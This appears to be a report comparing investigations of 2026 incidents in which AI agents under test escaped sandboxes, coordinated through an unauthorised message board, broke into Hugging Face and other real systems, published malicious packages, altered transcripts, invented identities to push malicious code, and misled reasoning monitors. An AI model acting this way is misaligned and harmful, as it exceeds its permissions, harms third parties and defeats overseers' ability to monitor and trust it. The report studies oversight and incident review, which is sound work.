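The May warning may have mattered most, because it came while OpenAI could still have changed the model that later led the attack. That model was in training while agents had the message board and unauthorised internet access. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate, and thinks this probably made the idea of the July message board more obvious. An earlier response might therefore have produced a model less inclined to look for one.

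The decision on 27 June is harder to excuse because the responders had worked out that agents were using the repository as a message board and as a route to other systems. Two days after staff allowed the test to continue, agents ran their own code inside the repository for the first time.

The agents' job was to attack software assigned to them, but the repository was part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Staff may have honestly thought that the agents were doing their job a little too broadly, because behaviour that looks like hacking is easy to dismiss in a test of hacking.

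The one transcript from June that Wijk and colleagues saw supports this part of OpenAI's account. In it, an agent noticed that others working on different tasks had made a bulletin board. So the day before the alert, OpenAI's records already contained evidence of unauthorised communication.

By 5 July, at least some people at OpenAI had known about a message board for more than a week. Yet OpenAI writes that neither the board's existence nor its significance was apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents, and doesn't explain why the information didn't reach them before staff allowed the tests to resume.

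An outside reviewer would want to know whom the May team told, who could have stopped the test in June, and whether the June responders took part in the July response. Interviews and internal messages could probably answer these questions. The agreement with METR and Redwood excluded OpenAI's investigation process, so the reviewers did not pursue them. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, separately from its technical report.

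OpenAI was franker in its summary of the incident than in the technical report it published the same day. In the report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the summary, it wrote that they "should have", and that weak escalation contributed to the incident. The evidence supports the summary's account.

### Two reports on one incident

The reports of 26 August share a subject but differ in focus. OpenAI's technical report is mainly a security chronology, and it also describes failed safeguards and planned repairs. Wijk and colleagues concentrate on how the agents reasoned, cooperated and altered records, and they include many quotations. The table covers both OpenAI's summary and its technical report.

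| Subject | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events before July | Dated events from 20 April, with missed warnings | A brief account and one transcript | Mostly OpenAI alone |
| Extent of the break-in | Servers, credentials and code taken | Technical details partly from company timelines | Mostly OpenAI alone |
| Training, safeguards and repairs | Detailed | Outside the agreement | OpenAI alone |
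| Size and organisation of the group | Examples, with few numbers | Counts of agents and messages, and histories of joint projects | Mostly the reviewers alone |
| Models responsible | Mainly the internal research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol | The same, at about 95% and 5% | Agree |
| Deceiving people | Little evidence | Rare and weak evidence | Agree |
| Altered transcripts | No observed effect on the logs its graders and monitors see | Altered outputs in at least 96 | Hard to reconcile |
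| Reason for the attack | Mainly a search for solutions | Mainly a search for information about the scorer | Differ in emphasis |

The outside reviewers did not see or check OpenAI's report before publication, and OpenAI does not individually endorse their findings. When the two reports agree, readers still have to ask whether the reviewers and OpenAI used separate evidence.

OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues appear to have investigated one of the same incidents using different evidence. Some agents wanted to replace the software they were supposed to attack with a version that was easier to attack. Wijk and colleagues found in the transcripts that agents seemed to have placed altered versions in the package repository, but they never saw the repository deliver one to a target. OpenAI confirmed from its own systems that software in the repository had been replaced, and it found no evidence that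 any machine had run the altered software. The transcripts show what the agents were trying to do, and OpenAI's evidence makes it much more likely that the plan failed.

The two accounts also differ on what this project had to do with Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that the agents' actions against its own infrastructure did not contribute to the events that led to the compromise. This may be right about the technical route. But in the reviewers' sample of 100 agents that joined the attack, 25 appeared to hope that it would help them reset the software they were supposed to attack. For those agents, the two efforts were part of the same plan, a connection that a security chronology can easily miss.

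OpenAI also gives more attention to restraint. It quotes agents that refused to join because the activity was clearly unethical, says that some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data, and concludes that some ethical boundaries "could remain active". But it does not say how many agents held back, so the reviewers' participation rate of over 90% is the better guide to how common restraint was.

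The reports complement each other on how agents gave one another permission. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. Wijk and colleagues found an agent that gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when none replied. The reviewers also measured the reach of this process, finding that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that originated with a single coordinator.

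OpenAI's technical report mentions the agents' attempts to trick the evaluator, but not their mistaken belief that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. In its summary, OpenAI explains this belief at length and says it led many agents to keep attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag. On this point, the summary is closer to the reviewers' account than to the technical report.

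The summary also allows a small check on the reviewers' paraphrases. In one paraphrased passage, an agent considers whether to help another with a software bug. OpenAI printed what appears to be the original, which begins, "Could inspect commit history around fix for adjacent dangerous bugs, help peer." Evidently, OpenAI did not think this passage too sensitive to print. The paraphrase is smoother but keeps the meaning, including the agent's admission that the work would not help with its own task. This is reassuring, but one accurate paraphrase is little evidence that the harder passages were also paraphrased accurately.

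### CrowdStrike's role

OpenAI engaged CrowdStrike as a security adviser. The firm was neither part of OpenAI's staff nor an independent reviewer in the way METR and Redwood were. By OpenAI's account, CrowdStrike had been involved since the early days of the response, so it started well before the reviewers did.

In the technical report, OpenAI gives CrowdStrike the jobs of validating key findings and helping to identify changes to technology, policies and procedures. Combining these jobs is useful to a client because people who understand a break-in can often say how to prevent the next one. But an adviser that helps choose the changes is poorly placed to judge them afterwards.

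After a break-in, companies often have a security firm assist their outside lawyers, as OpenAI did with CrowdStrike. One reason is that opponents in a lawsuit may then find it harder to obtain the firm's work, though OpenAI doesn't give this as its reason. The arrangement can make CrowdStrike's findings less likely to become public, but it doesn't make them less accurate.

OpenAI's report contains no separate section by CrowdStrike. It doesn't specify which records the firm examined, whether the firm traced the agents' actions itself or checked OpenAI's reconstruction, or whether it disagreed with anything. Readers can therefore take CrowdStrike's involvement as a sign that OpenAI sought expert help, but not as confirmation of any particular figure, such as the 41 Hugging Face servers on which agents ran code. A short statement from CrowdStrike listing the findings it had confirmed, and the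 evidence it used, would be much more useful.

### What changed because outsiders asked

The reviewers influenced the inquiry most by making OpenAI measure what it had left out. On 12 August, OpenAI confirmed that most of the attack was missing from the early transcripts. The next day, the reviewers specified the data they would need to check a fuller set. OpenAI replied on 14 August that it could provide most of that data, and the reviewers had the new transcripts on 15 August.

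OpenAI could produce the fuller set of records within eight days of the warning from Wijk and colleagues partly because the set was narrower than their first request. They still consider it close to complete for the agents and dates they were examining. Asking precisely for the most important records evidently worked better than asking for everything.

All the charts in the published review and most of its analysis come from the fuller set. OpenAI's security staff were tracing a break-in and had little reason to assemble that set for their own work.

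It is harder to tell how much the reviewers changed OpenAI's conclusions. OpenAI acknowledges that their work informed its analysis but doesn't identify where. Its explanation of the agents' motives moved closer to the reviewers' explanation between July and 26 August, when its summary added the mistaken belief about the scorer. The reviewers had been sending OpenAI drafts since 1 August, so they may have influenced this change. But OpenAI's researchers were reading the same kind of evidence and could have reached the same conclusion themselves.

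Hugging Face applied a different kind of outside pressure. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, the company's chief executive, met OpenAI executives and announced on 25 July that he had asked OpenAI to release details of the attack for others in the industry to study, and to provide $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence. OpenAI published a detailed report a month later, but it had its own reasons for doing so, and the effect of Delangue's request is unclear.

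### Checking the repairs

OpenAI's planned fixes correspond fairly closely to the failures it describes. The technical report lists many of them under "Changes made", although OpenAI describes several as still in development. The table shows their status on 26 August, according to OpenAI.

| Failure | Repair | State |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reached the internet through a shared service | Restrict outside connections, with separate controls around the sandbox and the wider network | Under way |
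| Agents escaped from their sandboxes | Run high-risk code in more strongly isolated virtual machines | Required for high-risk work |
| No monitor read the agents' reasoning during the tests | Monitor all tool-using training and tests of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Required |
| Staff let a test continue after an alert | Pause after the most severe alerts unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | Expected of staff |
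| Staff needed days to find and stop every version of the model | Build a tool to stop runs by agent, test or type of work | In development |
| Warnings did not reach the right people | Define when to escalate, who must respond and who can stop a run | In development |
| Training rewarded cheating and unauthorised communication | Reward agents for stopping safely when a task is broken, and teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions | Under way |

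OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But during its investigation, OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. If the current system benefited from that work, the incident is no longer a fair test of it. An outside reviewer could test the system on cases that OpenAI had not seen, including some in which agents wrote less openly about their plans.

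An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it. On 27 June, responders traced a real alert to its source but still advised that the test could continue. Under the 30-minute rule, they should have paused the test, because they could not have shown that the alert was false. But the rule covers the most severe alerts from the new monitors that read agents' reasoning, and the June alert came from an ordinary security tool. OpenAI is still deciding which other warning signs should trigger a similar response.

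METR and Redwood did not test any of the repairs. To check the 30-minute rule, a later reviewer would need a list of every severe alert showing when staff received it and when they paused the run, or why they let it continue. OpenAI could supply this list without revealing how it trains its models. A reviewer could also stage an alert without warning the people on call and time how long they take to stop the run.

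## How other agent incidents of 2026 were reviewed, and who can require a review

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July led Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search its own test records for similar cases, and it found three. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests.

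The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve secret data. An outside firm, Irregular, built the environments. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, they did.

### What Anthropic found in its own records

The most damaging case involved Claude Opus 4.7. In four runs, it attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke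 into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the company was real.

On 23 July, Anthropic started looking for incidents and stopped all its cyber tests. It identified the three incidents the next day. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Hugging Face had detected its intruder without help, but the public account of these three incidents began entirely with Anthropic's transcripts.

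Anthropic's first search, which used AI agents to review 141,006 runs, missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic (2026) later reported that it came across these runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR. They included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems. As with OpenAI's early transcripts, the company found the gap only while preparing for an outside review.

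Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass picked out 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%, that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

The search found all four known incidents, which is only modest evidence that it works. The exact 95% confidence interval for the share of such incidents it would catch is about 40% to 100%. Anthropic already knew what these four looked like, and it used Claude to read Claude's transcripts, a conflict of interest like the one Wijk and colleagues faced with GPT-5.6 Sol.

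### A revised explanation

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. Its main reason was that the models had written that they were in a simulation. The company now accepts that it relied too heavily on those statements. It believes the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and were willing to risk harm to finish a task.

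Much of the evidence for this comes from resampling. Researchers restart a model from a chosen point in a transcript, often after changing its input, and check whether it acts differently.

| Model | What the original runs seemed to show | What resampling added |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | It knew the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise | It attacked much less often when given clues that nobody had authorised the attack |
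| Mythos 5 | It thought it was in a simulation | It stopped only when the evidence of the real internet was unambiguous |
| Research model | It stopped once it realised the target was real | It carried on attacking in most reruns |

The research model's result is the most important correction. In July, Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because its newest model was the one that stopped. The reruns suggest that it stopped largely by luck, which nobody could have learned from the original transcript. Anthropic could run these experiments because it still had the models, whereas OpenAI had deactivated the one that led the attack on Hugging Face.

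Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. GPT-5.6 Sol made a similar mistake when it read OpenAI's transcripts too charitably. One remedy is to have a model judge what happened without seeing the reasoning. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 single outputs from the run, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

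The assessment is harsher than the July disclosure in other ways too. Anthropic reports for the first time that Opus 4.7 deleted records. It also simulated the Mythos 5 scenario, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. These figures may not carry over to real systems, since the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated.

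Anthropic published the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, so outsiders can check its interpretation of the case it considers most worrying. It also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. As written, these terms avoid two of the main limits of the Hugging Face review, its narrow date range and its six days on site.

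### When the tester needs a reviewer

Developers hire firms like Irregular partly to get an outside view of their models. But Irregular had built the environments where all four Claude incidents took place, and neither it nor Anthropic noticed the open connection until July. Irregular therefore became a party to the incidents. Anthropic did its first review with Irregular, which was also conducting its own investigation.

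This cooperation was practical because each company held part of the evidence, but both have an interest in how readers understand the word "misunderstanding". To find out who was supposed to close the connection, an investigator would need the two companies' correspondence, the history of the environment's settings and its network logs. The access Anthropic describes giving METR covers Anthropic's own transcripts and employees, so METR would also need Irregular's cooperation.

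The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had to investigate one of its own cyber tests. AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* (2026) that agents in the test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. The agents did not have to escape containment, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters.

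In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public project on GitHub, a site where developers share code. It invented several identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence that any of the agents had caused real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

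On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour. They then reviewed all 122 runs through automated scanning and expert reading and counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
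| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The models differed strikingly, but the nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent. One agent left messages on GitHub offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. AISI says most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent.

AISI ran the agents, so it had the kind of records that a developer would normally hold, including the transcripts and network traffic. GitHub had the records of the accounts and the proposed changes. Together they removed what the agents had left on the site. This protected other users, but an outside reviewer would need to know whether AISI and GitHub had copied the material before removing it.

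AISI was fairly open about its own mistakes. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable by the intended route. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch these tests in real time, and it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It also published a longer technical report, but it decided for itself what counted as an unsanctioned action and how much weight to give its own errors. AISI said it intended to bring in METR for an independent review, but they had not yet agreed on its scope.

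A reviewer would also want to examine the dates. Mythos 5 began attacking people through GitHub on 25 July, two days after Anthropic stopped its own cyber tests because it suspected its models had reached the internet. An early warning to every organisation testing the same model with its filters off might have prevented some of the attacks. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, the day before AISI discovered its incident.

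In its assessment of the four incidents in Irregular's environments, Anthropic found no attempt by Mythos 5 to conceal evidence or coordinate with other agents. AISI found attempts at both within days of starting to look. Both accounts may be accurate, since the conditions differed, but a reviewer who had seen only Anthropic's transcripts would have underestimated what the model was inclined to do.

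Anthropic later examined AISI's case and found serious overreach and dishonesty, according to Arghire (2026) in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*. AISI also reported that the rate of attacks did not fall when its researchers stated explicitly that a real person was on the other side, according to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza*. If that account is right, AISI has run one of the experiments METR asked for in July, which was to make the harm to a third party more obvious and see whether the agent would still go ahead.

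Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists practices that the company now asks every organisation to follow when testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Testers should block internet access by default, confirm that each task has a solution, tell the model what is off limits and monitor runs as they happen. These are sensible ways to prevent an incident, but none of the listed practices requires testers to preserve their transcripts and logs for an outside investigator, which would be easy to add.

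METR also runs agents in its own tests, and those agents could hack third parties too. METR (2026) said on 31 August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of this, and promised a fuller update. It also disclosed two attempts by outsiders to get into its systems. In March attackers stole a key for using public models, and in May attackers probed its public-facing systems. METR believes no sensitive information was reached in either case. A reviewer that collects confidential records from several laboratories is an attractive target.

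OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all turned to METR for a review. If METR found an incident in its own tests, it would need a reviewer from outside these four organisations, and few others have similar experience.

### Agents on government websites

The searches that began in July also turned up many less serious cases. In October, Anthropic reported that during tests, Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including those of US federal, state and local governments. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* recounts that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police. Its instructions were to perform example tasks on random web pages, and one page had a tip form.

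In another case, Mythos 5 was trying to work out where someone had taken a photograph. It could not use a government property map in the normal way, so it found access tokens and sent requests directly to the map's server. It also obtained a token from a state agency's website to get data without paying the agency's fee.

The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* ("Anthropic's AI model sent police a false tip in a murder case"), citing Bloomberg, also reports that Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form. Anthropic considered these cases less serious than the earlier ones and said the consequences were minimal.

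Anthropic investigated by reading test transcripts. It withheld the names of the affected agencies at their request, to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from checking Anthropic's account against the agencies' records. Philadelphia is a partial exception, because the police there confirmed that they had received the tip, dated 18 July, and had treated it as spam. This supports Anthropic's account of one form but does little to show how many others there were.

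OpenAI had similar cases. It confirmed in September that its agents had interfered with websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to The Insider, Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, separately recorded a crude, unsuccessful attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents that were probably OpenAI's. Transluce's finding is useful because it did not depend on the developer searching its own files. OpenAI also admitted to activity outside the United States, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions the hacking of an Australian government website.

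### A review that started before any incident

METR had already tried a different approach in February 2026, when it examined what AI agents working inside a company could do if they turned against it, without waiting for something to go wrong. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covers 16 February to 16 March.

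Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information such as how its staff used the models. METR tested the models and sent each company a private report before writing the public one.

METR grouped its findings under means (the harmful actions agents could take), motive (why they might try) and opportunity (which depends on the company's safeguards). The main conclusion of METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing.

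Past incidents provided some of the evidence about motive. The 44 cases METR had documented by then showed that agents from several developers sometimes acted against instructions. However, METR could document only incidents that someone had noticed. The break-in by the early version of Opus 4.6 happened in January, before METR's assessment period began, but Anthropic did not discover it until August and so could not have told METR about it before then.

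The Frontier Risk Report has a major advantage over an incident review because METR could run the models instead of inferring what they might do from what they had done. METR could also compare four companies. But a month's assessment of general risks can't establish which credential an agent used or whether a particular customer's data left a server. METR warned in May that a group of agents might operate unnoticed inside a company. Two months later OpenAI's agents did something close to this, and the incident still needed its own investigation.

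METR's May statement about redactions was nearly the same as the one in the Hugging Face review. METR later had much deeper access to one company but could not offer readers as much reassurance.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September, Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. These evaluators would already know a company's systems when an incident occurred, so they would not have to spend their first days learning how it stored its transcripts.

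OpenAI ran a similar pilot review with METR and Redwood from 21 July to 11 August, overlapping with the Hugging Face review. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each organisation sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The researchers had deep access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They worked under escort on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

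The pilot gave the evaluators better access to OpenAI, but publication was much more restricted than in the Hugging Face review. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not decide on their own to reveal what OpenAI had removed. In the Hugging Face review, they could state publicly whether redactions affected their conclusions.

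METR had a similar experience at Anthropic, where it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes the resulting report, published on 5 November after 11 weeks of work, as separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents. According to a German translation of METR's summary on the website uncutnews, METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR conceded that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

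Anthropic had announced a broader arrangement three weeks before that report came out. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, said that Anthropic had begun giving employee-like access to a METR team, which would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. It says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is difficult to achieve, since an evaluator can't study an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation.

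OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. According to ITPro, OpenAI offered assessors some of the resources its own researchers use. Depending on the evaluation, these include versions of models, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. The list doesn't include records of which credentials agents had used, which an incident investigator would need.

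Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are the most detailed. A team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for removals just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

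Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee in conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason to answer, since readers will notice a refusal. But the requirement could also delay or weaken a finding about management, where a frank conversation may be the only evidence.

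Critics thought the agreements fell short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI could choose which employees Apollo spoke to and could withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Transluce could use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI had approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones has a conflict of interest because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms it describes support the criticism.

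thezvi agreed that this was not employee-level access, but welcomed the agreements and considered all four evaluators good choices. That is a fair judgement. For the purpose of investigating incidents, the most useful part is Apollo's plan to examine whether models have tried to undermine safeguards during internal use. It will receive records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have flagged, which could lead it to an incident that OpenAI had dismissed.

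### Audits and incident investigations

An audit and an incident investigation need different powers. An auditor checks whether a company's controls are adequate over a set period, and can usually plan the work and examine a sample. An incident investigator starts with a known failure and has to trace it, often through other organisations' records and before anyone deletes them. A company could pass its annual audit even if nobody were entitled to investigate a later break-in.

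The embedded-evaluator agreements are closer to audits, though the evaluators stay longer than most auditors would. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September, is also about routine oversight. Anthropic says it promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI says it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reported that the accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable.

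| Arrangement | Type of review | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's agreement with METR on four incidents | Incident investigation | Transcripts, and staff who may share confidential information | METR investigates independently of Anthropic's published assessment |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Continuing assessment | Similar to an employee's | METR publishes its results |
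| OpenAI's agreement with Apollo | Assessment over four months | Selected models, training data and flagged behaviour | Two reports, with redactions that Apollo can explain |
| White House accord | Routine audit or evaluation | For each company to agree with its evaluator | For each company to agree with its evaluator |

AISI, like a private evaluator, cannot require a laboratory to give it access to a model. It receives advanced models under voluntary agreements with the laboratories, according to Country News. It could investigate its own incident thoroughly because it had run the agents itself. If the same agents had misbehaved inside Anthropic, AISI would have needed the company's permission to investigate.

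### Who can compel a review

In October, after Anthropic's report on government websites, the Trump administration told AI companies to notify anyone affected by such incidents and to fix the problems. Notification is useful because a service owner can then search its own logs, but it is not a review. The Insider attributes a statement on the matter to the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's new AI oversight body. As quoted, the Force relayed Anthropic's assurance that the activity had stopped and relied on what the company had told it.

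Congress can question companies and outside experts in public. On 30 September, METR's president testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) discusses the Hugging Face attack and patterns across the industry. Congressional committees can also subpoena documents, but they seldom have the staff to analyse a thousand long transcripts, so they would probably need help from the same small group of evaluators.

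The European Union has the clearest legal power over the models themselves. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. It can also evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model and its source code. It can fine a developer that refuses. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

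These powers could support an incident investigation as well as a routine check. But the Act has exemptions for research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, so it could argue that the Act did not cover that model. It would find that argument harder to make about GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public. The Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets, so the Commission might learn much more than it could publish.

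Two California bills introduced in 2025 were mainly about who could be trusted to assess AI, rather than about giving a public investigator the right to seize records after a break-in. As first drafted, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors.

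A lawsuit can force a company to produce records without any new law. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack just one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. In such a case, the state can ordinarily demand internal messages and question employees under oath. It could ask why OpenAI let the tests continue after the alert of 27 June, which METR and Redwood had agreed not to investigate. But litigation can take years, the parties may settle before trial, and a court can keep sensitive evidence sealed.
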